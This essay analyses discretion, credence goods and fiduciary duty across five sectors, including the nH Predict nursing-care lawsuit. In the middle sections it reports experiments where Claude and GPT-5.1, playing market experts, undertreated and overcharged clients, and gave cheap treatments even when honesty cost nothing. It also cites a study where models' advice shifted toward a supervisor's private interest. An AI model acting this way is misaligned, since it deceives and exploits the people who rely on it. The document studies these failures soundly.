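# Discretion without oversight: AI in finance, law, medicine, insurance and public services

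## What do advisers, lawyers, doctors, insurers and benefit offices have in common?

Financial advisers, lawyers, doctors, insurers and public benefit offices all hold discretion, the power to choose among several permitted actions that affect another person's interests, such as their savings, liberty, health or income. The person or institution with that power is the intermediary, and the client, patient, policyholder or claimant whose interests depend on it is the exposed party. Economists study this arrangement as the principal-agent problem. Courts have dealt with parts of it for much longer through the law of fiduciaries, who are legally bound to use their power in another's interest. Organisations in all five sectors now use AI systems to prepare advice or shape decisions, and some of those systems advise the public without a professional in between.

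A dispute over nursing care shows most of what these fields have in common. In May 2022 Gene Lokken, aged 91, fell at his home in Wisconsin and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered him under Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private companies to provide the US public health insurance for older people. After he had spent a month without physical activity, his doctor cleared him for physical therapy, and the insurer paid for his stay in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July. It then told him that more days there "are not medically necessary". The family appealed and lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility a year later. This account comes from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by his estate and seven other plaintiffs, and remains an allegation.

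### Discretion, exposure and limited monitoring

The phrase "medically necessary" does not fix a number of days, so reviewers have discretion over how long a stay lasts. A reviewer could have ended Lokken's stay on 20 July or let it run into August, and defended either choice using the plan's wording.

Exposure means that the person bears the consequences and cannot easily avoid them. Lokken was relearning how to balance on a leg that had lost its strength, and if the insurer did not pay, his family would have to.

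Monitoring means observing and judging how an intermediary uses discretion, which is different from seeing the result. The Lokkens saw the result at once, and the insurer explained when it rejected the appeal that Mr. Lokken could feed himself and needed little help with washing. But they could not see how anyone had weighed those facts against the therapist's notes, which recorded weakness and paralysis. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on nH Predict, a program that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients and estimates how long the patient should need care. They say that when patients and doctors asked for the program's reports, staff called the information proprietary and refused. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, asked after each denial which doctor had made the decision, and she says the insurer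 would not give her a name.

The problem is smaller when any one of these elements is missing. A retired builder who hires a contractor to work on her house leaves the contractor plenty of discretion and has her house at stake, but she can monitor the work. She can spot a bad choice and stop it, or at least prove it afterwards. A pension clerk who pays a fixed sum from a fixed birthday has no discretion, even though the pensioner may never see the calculation. The rule may be bad or the clerk may make an arithmetic error, but anyone with the rule and a birth certificate can find the error. A customer who can't tell that a wine merchant is selling him a dull bottle has little at stake, because he loses only the price of the bottle.

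A rigid rule like the pension clerk's moves discretion to whoever wrote it. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and disciplined staff who departed from the projections. If so, the staff who handled Lokken's file had little discretion left, and the people who built the program and set the target held most of it. UnitedHealth denies this in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which each side summarised its case, and says that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how the company built nH Predict and whether it meant the program to replace doctors. The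 plaintiffs had sued in November 2023, so it took them more than two years of litigation to get that far in finding out whether doctors or the program made the decisions, and a family with only a letter from the insurer could not have found out.

People who see only results also struggle to know when to object. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024, rather than ended stays like Lokken's. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. The patients who appealed probably had better cases than the rest, so 95% is not the error rate for all denials. Still, it would be odd if none of the other 82% were winnable.

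Openness alone would not solve this, because much professional work is a credence good. This is a service where the buyer cannot judge whether it was needed or done well, even after receiving it.

### The principal-agent problem

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some authority to decide. (The agent here is a person or a firm; the software sense of the word comes later.) If both pursue their own ends, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which here includes pay schemes, budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct or promising compensation for bad. Even with both,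 the agent's decisions will usually differ somewhat from those that would serve the principal best, and Jensen and Meckling call the cost of this difference the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

An investor who pays a second adviser to check the first is monitoring. If the first adviser buys insurance to compensate clients he wrongs, he is bonding. Residual loss is what the investor still loses because the advice was slightly worse than it should have been, and she may never know its size. Jensen and Meckling wrote about shareholders and managers, but they stressed that the problem was general and named mutual companies, government authorities and bureaus among the places it occurs.

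*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the standard account of the problem with paying an agent for good results. The outcome is x = x(a, θ), where a is the agent's action and θ is chance. The principal sees only x, so she can't tell whether a poor outcome reflects a careless agent or bad luck. Economists call this hidden action. If she could see a, the contract could simply penalise the wrong action. Because she can't, she has to tie the agent's pay to x, which makes him bear risk unrelated to his conduct.

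In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. When the owner can observe his effort, the best contract pays a flat fee of 1/4 and he supplies effort of 1. When she can observe only the breakdown date, the best contract pays him more the longer the machine runs, and he supplies effort of 1/2. The machine then lasts half as long on average, and the two parties' combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Nobody cheats, and the loss arises entirely because the owner cannot observe the repairman's effort.

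In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) warned against taking the word "effort" literally and stressed how many situations the model fits. For advisers and doctors, the hidden action is often the choice of fund or operation. Holmstrom also proved in 1979 that additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. So a partial record of how a decision was made has value even when full observation is impossible or too expensive.

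The principal in the model has advantages that real principals often lack. The owner knows when her machine has stopped, and she writes the repairman's contract. In practice, a client may never learn that a different legal argument would have won, and benefit claimants don't set their caseworkers' pay.

### The five sectors compared

| Sector | Who holds the discretion | What is at stake | What the exposed party can see | Who pays the intermediary |
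|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | The adviser and the adviser's firm | Savings, retirement income | Stated fees; returns, which also depend on markets | The client, or a product provider through commission |
| Law | The lawyer | Money, liberty, legal rights | The bill, the filings and the result, but seldom the options the lawyer passed over | The client, an insurer, public legal aid, or a share of the award |
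| Medicine | The treating doctor | Health, life | Symptoms and recovery, but seldom whether another treatment would have worked better | The patient, an insurer or a public health system |
| Insurance | Claims reviewers, and whoever sets their rules and targets | Care or compensation, and the cost of going without | The decision and a stated reason | Policyholders and employers through premiums; in Medicare Advantage, also the federal government |
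| Public benefits | Caseworkers and the agency's managers | Income, housing, care at home | The notice and the amount | Taxpayers |

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives the standard argument for why people rely on financial advisers, lawyers and doctors. It would be wasteful for everyone to train in all three professions for the few occasions when they need one, so people hand the task to an expert, along with the power to carry it out. No contract can list in advance everything the expert ought to do with that power.

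The last column can reveal conflicts of interest, in which the intermediary, or someone it answers to, gains from a choice that is worse for the exposed party. An adviser on commission earns more from some products than from others. A surgeon who charges by the operation has a reason to operate too often, because advising against surgery earns nothing. An insurer has already collected its premiums and federal payments when a claim arrives, and keeps what it does not spend. Changing the payment arrangement rarely removes the conflict. A doctor on a fixed budget, for example, has a reason to treat too little.

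### Acting for a person and deciding about one

Advisers, lawyers and doctors, in the first three rows of the table, act for the person. Insurers and agencies, in the last two, make decisions about the person while also guarding money that belongs to others or to themselves. This difference matters for every later judgement about AI. A lawyer who settles a case early because it suits her diary has failed by the standards of her own profession. When a benefit office refuses an ineligible claimant, it has done its job, even if the refusal hurts the claimant badly.

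Insurers also worry about hidden action, but by the people they cover and those who treat them. When Holmstrom applied his model to insurance, the agent was the policyholder, who might drive less carefully once covered, and the model yielded the deductible, the first part of a loss that the policyholder bears. Health insurers worry that patients and providers will use care that they do not need. Their main defence is prior authorisation, which requires the insurer to approve a service before it will pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* says that insurers use it to cut unnecessary or low-value care and restrain costs, and reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees in 2026 are in plans that require it for skilled nursing stays.

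So a costly refusal is not in itself evidence of abuse. An adviser can be judged on whether the choice was best for the client, but an insurer is more fairly judged on whether it honestly applied the standard that it promised or that the law imposed. The Lokken case has narrowed to much the same test. The court kept two of the plaintiffs' seven claims, both about the insurance contract, and the judge framed the remaining question as whether the insurer had kept to its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

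Whether someone acts for a person or decides about them depends on their role, not their profession. A physician who reviews claims as an insurer's medical director decides about patients she has never met. A liability insurer acts for its policyholder when it hires a lawyer to defend him in court. Neither role settles who counts as a fiduciary. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that employers have discretion over interests central to their employees' welfare but are not their fiduciaries.

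### Four positions for an AI system

Sometimes AI is the professional's tool, as when a doctor has a program summarise a patient's record or a lawyer has one search for precedents. The professional still makes the choice, but the system carries out some of the discretion of the company that builds and maintains it as well as hers. Benthall and Shekman caution that calling an automated interface "AI" can blur the difference between its outputs and the continuing choices of engineers, designers and product managers. The client sees the same consultation as before and cannot tell whether the recommendation came from the professional or the software. However, a saved query and its output provide a record that a doctor's private reasoning never did. By Holmstrom's result, even an incomplete record is useful, provided that someone keeps it and the exposed party, or a person acting for them, can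 read it.

**The institution's decision system.** Here the software applies the discretion of the deployer, the organisation that uses it on claimants or policyholders. Managers exercise that discretion in advance, when they choose a model, a threshold or a target, and those choices then affect thousands of people. Such systems are also used to protect public money directly. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a pilot in traditional Medicare, active in six states since January 2026, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for items such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators before Medicare pays. The federal agency in charge says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the agency in March 2026 for records on the system's design, vendors and performance, alleging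 that the agency had failed to answer a request for them.

A decision system adds to the exposed party's difficulties mainly because its criteria are secret. The system can also make decisions easier to audit, since uniform records let an inspector compare refusals across thousands of cases, which no single patient can do. Staff may be misled too. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found in experiments that some models' recommendations shift towards the private interest of the supervisor they report to.

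**A direct adviser to the public.** When someone asks a chatbot about a loan or a symptom, no professional stands between them and the developer, whose choices in training and updating the system shape the answer. Lange describes the relationship in terms close to the three elements above: the developer has discretionary control, users are vulnerable to that control, and they come to rely on the chatbot as they return to it over weeks and months. Users cannot inspect the training data or the evaluations, so they cannot verify whose interests the system serves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the example of a user who seeks advice on small-business loans from a platform that has taken money from payday lenders.

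One objection is that an assistant is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that any duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the system. A better reply here is that the developer of a hosted assistant can change its behaviour after release, while a hammer's maker has no control over it once it is sold. This reply is weaker for a model that users download and run themselves, a case Lange leaves open. Direct advisers can also reduce the original imbalance. A patient can ask one what a denial letter means and which records would address it, though he will find it hard to judge whether the advice is right.

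An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as purchases or benefit applications, with authority that a user has delegated. The user becomes a principal in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and the agent exercises discretion on the user's behalf within limits that the developer has set. A user can ignore a chatbot's advice, but an agent may complete a purchase before the user looks at it. Benthall and Shekman relay a concern from earlier work on voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri that a product which appears to act for its user may have a built-in conflict of interest. A log of each step would let the user check what the agent bought and from whom, but it would not include a cheaper offer that the agent never retrieved.

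## Why can the weaker party not protect itself by comparing, checking or switching?

Buyers in most markets protect themselves without much help from the law. They compare offers, check what they receive, and go elsewhere next time if they don't like it. This works when a buyer can recognise a good purchase. A shopper can inspect a coat before paying and judge a wine by drinking it. Neither inspection nor use is enough to judge the quality of credence goods, a category Darby and Karni (1973) introduced.

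Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). In the first, the client does not know what she needs but can see afterwards whether her problem has gone, as with a car repair. In the second, she never observes the quality at all. Much financial advice is closer to the second, because a fund's return depends on the market as well as on whether the fund suited the investor.

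An expert can exploit this ignorance by undertreatment, selling a cheap remedy that does not solve the problem, or by overtreatment, selling a costly remedy where a cheap one would have worked. The expert can also overcharge by billing for more than they delivered, like a lawyer who spends four hours on a contract and bills for ten. A car owner discovers undertreatment when the engine fails again. Overtreatment is harder to catch, because an unnecessary overhaul also leaves the car running. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions one check, inspecting the replaced part for defects, but a legal opinion or a course of physiotherapy leaves no part to inspect.

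### A worked market

Dulleck and colleagues tested a market with people, and later studies repeated it with AI systems. Four experts compete for four clients. Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be serious or minor, and only the expert can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the client. One treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the other costs 2 and solves only a minor one. Each expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment. A client who picks an expert must accept whichever treatment the expert chooses and pay for it even if it fails. A client who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

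Suppose that nothing restrains the expert. Once a client has committed herself, he earns most by giving her the cheap treatment and charging the higher of his two prices, whatever her problem is. If that price is p, her expected gain is

½(10 − p) + ½(0 − p) = 5 − p.

The client enters only if this is at least 1.6, so p can be at most 3. Competition cannot push p lower, because at 2 the expert would only cover his costs. The client therefore expects 2, the expert earns 1 from each client, and total income across the market is 12. Everyone expects the fraud and the price already allows for it, but half the clients have a serious problem that no one solves.

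Suppose the client can now verify which treatment she received, so the expert has to charge the posted price for it. She still can't tell whether she needed it, but she can work out his incentives from the price list. If he makes more profit on the costly treatment, he will give it to everyone. Competition then brings its price down to 7, which leaves her with 3. If the cheap treatment is more profitable, everyone gets that one at a price of 3, and she expects 2 as before. At prices of 3 and 7, however, he earns 1 either way, and the model assumes that an expert with no reason to lie is honest. The client's problem is then always solved, at an average price of 5, which leaves her an expected 5. Experts with any other price list lose their customers. Total income doubles to 24. The whole increase comes from the serious problems, two in an average group of four clients. Treating one properly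 costs 4 more and produces a benefit of 10, a net gain of 6.

In this model, liability means the expert must solve the problem, so serious problems get the costly treatment. The expert can still give the cheap treatment for a minor problem and bill for the costly one, and a selfish expert always will. His average cost is 4, competition brings the price to 5, and the client again expects 5 out of a total of 24. Overcharging is therefore universal under liability, but it wastes nothing because it only moves money between the two parties.

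The verifiable market requires much more of clients, who have to know the experts' costs and compare two profit margins. Few patients know what an operation costs the surgeon who performs it. This market also depends on experts being honest when they would gain nothing by lying.

### What people do in this market

In an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues with 936 participants, liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, as predicted, but verifiability had at best a minor one. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient when experts were free to leave problems unsolved.

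*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reprints the averages for competitive markets without liability. With no safeguard, experts undertreated 73% of serious problems, overcharged in 79% of the cases where they could, and received an average price of 5.35 instead of the predicted 3. Clients averaged 1.21 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market. Verifiability reduced undertreatment to 53% and raised clients' income to 2.18, still well below 5, partly because many clients chose experts who earned more by undertreating. Experts who found clients charged on average 4.06 for the cheap treatment and 6.41 for the costly one, making profits of about 2 and 0.4 respectively.

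Experts were more honest in the online version reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), which used participants in the United States. Only about 30% of experts planned to cheat at least one of their four clients. The share of clients who entered the market was 66% without safeguards and 78% with liability. The market produced 61% of the greatest possible income without safeguards, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability. It isn't clear why these experts were so much more honest than those of 2011. One possible reason is that Erlei's participants played each version once, while the earlier ones played repeated rounds and had time to learn that cheating was profitable. The human baseline for judging AI is therefore uncertain, but liability worked better than verifiability in both experiments.

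### When an AI system is the expert

Erlei next used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, as both clients and experts, and simulated 40 markets for each combination of rule and instruction. Every client entered the market when experts were liable, and none did otherwise. Staying out was usually the right choice, because experts with no stated objective, and those told to maximise their own payoff, cheated when the rules allowed it. But clients also avoided honest experts. Under verifiability, experts told to maximise the total payoff of both sides posted prices of 4 and 8, and no client approached them, even though doing so would have left a client with 4 on average.

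Instructions changed the experts' conduct a great deal, though not always in the expected direction. When Erlei told Claude to care only about fairness, it was mostly honest without any rules, but under verifiability it undertreated half of the serious problems. When told to maximise the total payoff, it overcharged 92% of the time under liability. Overcharging is consistent with that instruction because it leaves the total unchanged, but it would be inconsistent with a duty of loyalty, which concerns who gets the money.

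In the next experiment, people were the clients and Claude played the experts. Erlei told Claude that its choices would affect real participants, and instructed it to maximise the payoff of the person it played for. Without safeguards, between 44% and 50% of clients approached an AI expert, compared with 66% who approached a human one. Clients who did approach an AI expert fared badly. After adjusting for the mix of serious and minor problems, Erlei estimates that clients earned between 4.5 and 8.9 less per group of four than in the human market, and experts between 1.2 and 6.0 more. The ranges cover versions of the experiment in which Claude had seen no past records, records of AI-only markets, or records of human ones.

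Liability removed the difference in participation and restored the market's efficiency, but it did not protect the clients' share. In two of the three versions, Claude charged 8, although competition should have brought the price down to 5, and clients earned about 3.3 less per group than with human experts. In the third version, where Claude had seen records of AI-only markets, it charged 6 and clients earned more than with human experts.

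One result counts against the assumption that experts are honest when lying gains them nothing. After seeing 300 records from the human market, Claude posted verifiable prices of 4 and 8, which gave a profit of 2 on either treatment. 67% of clients entered, about as many as with human experts. Claude then gave all of them the cheap treatment, although giving each client the right one would have earned the expert just as much. Equal margins are a reasonable, if imperfect, sign of honesty in human experts, but they were not one here. A client who knew the costs and did the arithmetic correctly would still have chosen this expert.

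### Disclosing the AI's objective

In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could delegate pricing and treatment to Claude, and a large majority did. Delegation rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when the experts could also choose Claude's objective. The most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own payoff and maximising the total payoff, and about a fifth chose fairness. A small majority therefore chose an objective that gave the client some weight.

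Clients chose very differently when they could see that objective. In the market without safeguards, the self-interested AI had the lowest prices, at 3 and 5, while the AI that maximised the total charged 4 and 8. A client comparing prices would choose the self-interested AI. But it gave everyone the cheap treatment and billed 5 for it, so the client could expect to gain 5 − 5 = 0. The more expensive AI usually treated honestly and left her with about 4. When objectives were hidden, 53% of clients chose the self-interested AI and 20% chose the one that maximised the total. Disclosure changed those shares to 11% and 58%.

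When clients could see which objective experts had chosen for the AI, the market reached 74% of its maximum income without any other safeguard. It reached only 51% or 52% when the objective was hidden or when experts could use only a self-interested AI. Clients earned 2.9 each when they could see the experts' choice and 1.7 when they could not. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference.

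However, experts had a reason to resist disclosure. They earned the most, 1.9 each, when the AI was self-interested and clients did not know it. They earned 1.5 each when they had chosen the AI's objective and clients could see it. The experts chose these objectives without knowing that clients might see them. If they had known, some who chose selfish objectives would presumably have switched to ones that attracted clients. This would not have hurt clients as long as the AI followed the objective shown to them.

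### Reputation and repeat dealings

A client who deals with the same expert repeatedly can punish bad service by leaving. Erlei and Meub tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and clients, first in single encounters and then over 16 rounds.

In the single encounters without safeguards, clients approached only the experts told to maximise the total payoff, which charged 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one. Under verifiability, clients accepted experts with no stated objective, which charged 4 and 7 and so earned more from the cheap treatment. They refused self-interested experts, which charged 5 and 9 and earned the same margin on both. Erlei and Meub conclude that these clients responded to the price level and ignored the information in the margins. Under liability, every client again entered the market.

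Over 16 rounds, prices fell and participation recovered. With self-interested experts and no verifiability, almost every client took part from the fourth round on. Erlei and Meub left liability out of these longer games. In the versions with reputation, clients could recognise an expert from one round to the next, but they knew only how he had treated them, not how he had treated others. Reputation should have no effect here if everyone is selfish and reasons perfectly. Experts have no reputation to protect in the last round, so they will cheat. Clients know this, so experts have nothing to protect in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

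The table gives the share of serious problems that experts undertreated in competitive markets without liability.

| Expert | No safeguard | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Dulleck and colleagues) | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
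| GPT-5.1, maximise total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Reputation and verifiability together halved undertreatment by the human experts, but they hardly affected GPT-5.1, whose conduct depended almost entirely on one sentence in its instructions. The benevolent instructions also had drawbacks. Experts told to care about fairness overtreated between a quarter and two-fifths of minor problems, apparently because the more expensive treatment made the two sides' payoffs more equal. Experts told to maximise the combined payoff lost money in the markets without verifiability, and a company could not run such a service for long without other income.

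Switching also concentrated clients among fewer experts when the experts were AI. An AI expert with any clients served between 2.5 and 4 of the four clients on average, compared with about 1.6 for a human expert. Clients moved together towards the lowest price, which did nothing to punish fraud.

Erlei and Meub also report that reputation sometimes raised and sometimes lowered clients' income, but these figures should be interpreted cautiously. Clients of self-interested experts earned 160 per group over the 16 rounds without reputation and only 55 with it, although the experts undertreated every serious problem and charged about 4 in both versions. The published averages imply that about 31% of the treated clients had serious problems without reputation and 52% with it, while the design calls for half. This difference explains most of the income gap, and a similar imbalance affects the income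 comparisons for verifiability. It does not affect the fraud rates in the table, because they count only serious problems.

Neither study shows how these models would treat a patient who asked about a lump. The instructions told the model to act as a participant and find a strategy for the game, and they called the two sides Player A and Player B to avoid moral overtones. Each study also tested only one model, and the two models behaved differently. Claude's clients never entered a market without liability, while GPT-5.1's sometimes did at the first encounter. Even so, a model with no instruction to be selfish may still exploit a client outside these games, so a deployer can't assume that it is safe to leave the objective unspecified.

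### Second opinions

In the worked market, a client cannot hear the diagnosis and then leave. Real clients often can, and *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when they do. In the model, some experts are honest and the rest are opportunistic. Prices are fixed, and the costly treatment is more profitable. A client can accept a recommendation or pay to find another expert. If the treatment fails, she can return to the first expert, which costs less than searching for a new one.

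This makes undertreatment a sales technique. Suppose a car will not start because it needs a new engine. An opportunistic mechanic who recommends the engine first may lose the customer to a second opinion. If he suggests new wiring instead, she is likely to agree. When the car fails again a few days later, going back to him is less trouble than finding someone else, so he sells her the engine as well. The same mechanic may also sell an engine to a customer who needs only wiring. Earlier models had experts either undertreating or overtreating, but in this one both frauds can exist at once.

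In this model, a larger share of honest experts can leave clients worse off, because clients become more willing to accept what experts tell them and the remaining dishonest experts take advantage. Better diagnostic ability can also increase deliberate undertreatment. Giving experts access to a client's earlier diagnoses does help. These results are theoretical and depend on the model's cost assumptions, and the model includes no data on how often mechanics or doctors behave this way.

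A chatbot could weaken an expert's hold on a client by making a second opinion almost free. But the client would still have to describe a problem she doesn't understand, and the chatbot couldn't inspect a car engine, for example. Its opinion would also be a less useful check if the first expert had relied on the same model, since both might make the same mistake.

Another approach is to separate diagnosis from treatment, so that whoever diagnoses the problem earns nothing from treating it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list this remedy in their survey of research since 2006. An AI system that only diagnoses could provide this separation, provided its developer takes no money from those who sell the treatments.

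### How far the laboratory results carry over

Experts in the market in the worked example diagnose every problem correctly and at no cost. Real professionals can make mistakes, so a failed treatment may mean that the doctor cheated, that he misjudged the case, or that the patient was unlucky. This is Holmstrom's hidden action again. It weakens the client's main protection, which is leaving after a bad result, because leaving also punishes honest experts.

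Reputation can discourage experts from using good tools. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports an experiment in which some participants played skilled experts, who diagnosed correctly 75% of the time, and others played unskilled ones, who were right half the time. Clients could not tell them apart. Both types could pay for an algorithmic aid that raised accuracy to 90% if they used it properly. When clients could recognise experts from round to round, the skilled ones were much less likely to buy it. Those who declined tended to believe that clients would see the purchase as a sign of low ability. A doctor might likewise avoid a useful program for fear of looking incompetent, or use it without telling the patient.

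Liability performed best in every experiment, but the version tested hardly exists outside the laboratory. The software required the expert to solve the problem, so no lawsuit was needed. No doctor can promise a cure, and an investor who loses money has to show that the advice was bad, not just that the market fell. Real liability also works after the event, through courts and insurers (a later section covers who bears it). Such an imperfect rule should produce results somewhere between those of no safeguard and full liability. The experiments do not show where, because none tested a rule that catches only some of the fraud.

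In the model, clients can also choose between experts and refuse them all. This describes advisers and lawyers fairly well, and doctors when the problem is not urgent, but not insurers or benefit offices. The Lokken family could not take the claim for nursing care to a competing insurer in July 2022, and a benefit claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. An insurer or agency can still do something close to undertreatment by refusing care or income that the rules require. But it posts no price for each decision and loses no customer that day, so liability is the only constraint in the model that still applies to it.

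Disclosing an AI system's objective looks like the cheapest safeguard in Erlei's results, but it is also the easiest to fake. Clients in the experiment saw the model's actual instruction because the experimenter controlled both the instruction and its disclosure. Erlei warns that clients will discount such statements unless a rule makes them credible, since every expert gains by claiming a benevolent objective. Even a true statement can mislead, because a commercial system's behaviour also depends on its training and on instructions from both developer and deployer. In the experiment, Claude still undertreated half of the serious problems under verifiability when it had the fairness instruction.

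Even reliable information may not leave the client better off. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models a single expert who sets the prices and a monitor who, with some probability, forces him to report his diagnosis truthfully. Once that probability is high enough, further monitoring increases the expert's profit and the client gains nothing, because he charges her the full value of an accurate diagnosis. Clients do better in the worked market because four experts compete there. A patient who can reach only one specialist is closer to Hu and Lei's case and might pay more for an honest diagnosis.

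## When does the law impose fiduciary duties on someone who holds discretion?

A client who cannot compare experts, check their work or leave them can still sue them. The strictest duties she can rely on in court are fiduciary duties, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025). A fiduciary owes the beneficiary single-minded loyalty. It must not profit from its position, or let its own interest conflict with the beneficiary's, unless the beneficiary gives fully informed consent.

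Most people who hold discretion over others do not owe them fiduciary duties. Laby, in *Advisors as Fiduciaries* (2020), contrasts investment advisers, whom US courts often treat as fiduciaries, with car mechanics, who owe their customers honesty and care but are not normally fiduciaries. Both sell a credence good, a service that the client can't judge, so selling one is not enough to make someone a fiduciary. Legal scholars disagree about what is enough.

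### Four accounts of the relationship

The most common account ties fiduciary duties to power over another person. Ernest Weinrib wrote in 1975 that a fiduciary has scope for discretion and can use it to change the other party's legal position, as an agent does by signing a contract that binds her principal. Paul Miller's later version replaces "legal position" with significant practical interests, so it also covers decisions about health and personal welfare. Both writers use "discretion" narrowly, to mean authority to change someone's position without asking first, such as a fund manager's authority to sell a client's shares. An adviser who only chooses what to recommend has discretion in the ordinary sense but not in this narrower one.

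In Tamar Frankel's account, which Laby also summarises, a fiduciary's power needs special rules because a client has to hand over power or property before the fiduciary can do the job, and the fiduciary can then use it for purposes the client didn't intend. A broker with authority to trade can use it to improve the client's portfolio or to earn commissions. Watching every trade would be expensive, so Frankel treats fiduciary duties as a substitute for monitoring.

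On a third account, which Lange sets out citing James Edelman's 2010 work, a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, expressly or by implication, to act in another's interest, when the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. The UK Supreme Court applies a similar test, asking whether someone consciously assumed responsibility for another's property or affairs, and knew or ought to have known that the other would expect loyalty. The test is objective, so an adviser who acts as a loyal one would can't escape the duty by proving that he privately meant to serve his own interests.

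Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are simply default contract terms, which the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Hardly any client would knowingly let her adviser take secret commissions, so a court reads a ban into the agreement. The theory explains why clients can waive the ban. But waiver is harder than in ordinary contract law, where people are often bound by small print they signed without reading. A fiduciary who wants to keep a profit must disclose all material facts and get the client's informed consent. Lange adds that the law typically holds fiduciaries to an undertaking even if their written terms disclaim it.

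### Advisers who hold no power

Under all four accounts, trustees owe fiduciary duties, since they control other people's property and have agreed to look after it. The accounts differ on advisers, because a client can ignore advice. Laby argues that courts nevertheless treat many advisers as fiduciaries, so someone can owe fiduciary duties without having power over a client's affairs.

His main example is SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1963. The firm published investment newsletters. It bought shares, recommended them to subscribers, and then sold its own at a profit without telling them it had owned any. It managed no subscriber's money and did not know whether anyone had followed its recommendations. The Court still held that it had breached its fiduciary duty.

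In Buxcel v. First Fidelity Bank, a South Dakota case, a couple wanted to buy a business, and their bank advised them to buy a grocery store from two of its other customers. They pledged their farm and home to do it. After the store failed, they learned that the sellers had owed the bank a great deal, and that the bank had wanted the sale so that it would not have to foreclose. The bank could not have forced the couple to buy anything, but the state's supreme court held that it had a fiduciary duty to tell them about the store's history.

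Miller, who defends the power account, says that advisers are not fiduciaries merely because they give advice, and cites a Canadian case, Hodgkinson v. Simms, which requires "something more". Laby replies that the judges listed trust, confidentiality and complexity as possible additional factors, and did not require power. Lionel Smith, another defender, argues that an adviser may have effective power over the client's decision, so that part of the client's autonomy passes to the adviser. Laby thinks advice does the opposite, since a lawyer who explains three options and the risks of each gives her client more control over his own affairs.

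Smith's reply is stronger for credence goods than Laby allows. A patient may be free to refuse an operation, but if he can't assess the surgeon's reasons, he has little basis for refusing. The dispute is also partly about what "discretion" means, since Laby accepts that advisers have it if the word includes choosing what to advise. But effective power does not solve the problem of the mechanic, who has just as much of it over a driver who knows nothing about engines.

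To decide whether an adviser is a fiduciary, Laby asks whether the adviser invited the client's trust and gave her reason to expect loyalty. He looks at how advisers present themselves, whether advice is their main role, and whether and how they are paid for it. A waiter who recommends a dirty hotel because it pays him for referrals is unlikely to be a fiduciary, since people don't go to a restaurant for disinterested advice about hotels. Laby offers these as considerations rather than a strict test, and admits that some decisions will look arbitrary.

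In the Hopcraft case, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged credit for their customers were not fiduciaries. Lenders had paid the dealers commissions that the three sets of customers knew little or nothing about, and the Court of Appeal had found for the customers. The customers may well have trusted the dealers to find a good loan, but that was not enough. A dealer who offers to find finance is still trying to sell a car, and no reasonable onlooker would think he had put his own interest aside. The Supreme Court accepted that someone can become a fiduciary by undertaking to give disinterested advice, but not merely by being able to influence a decision.

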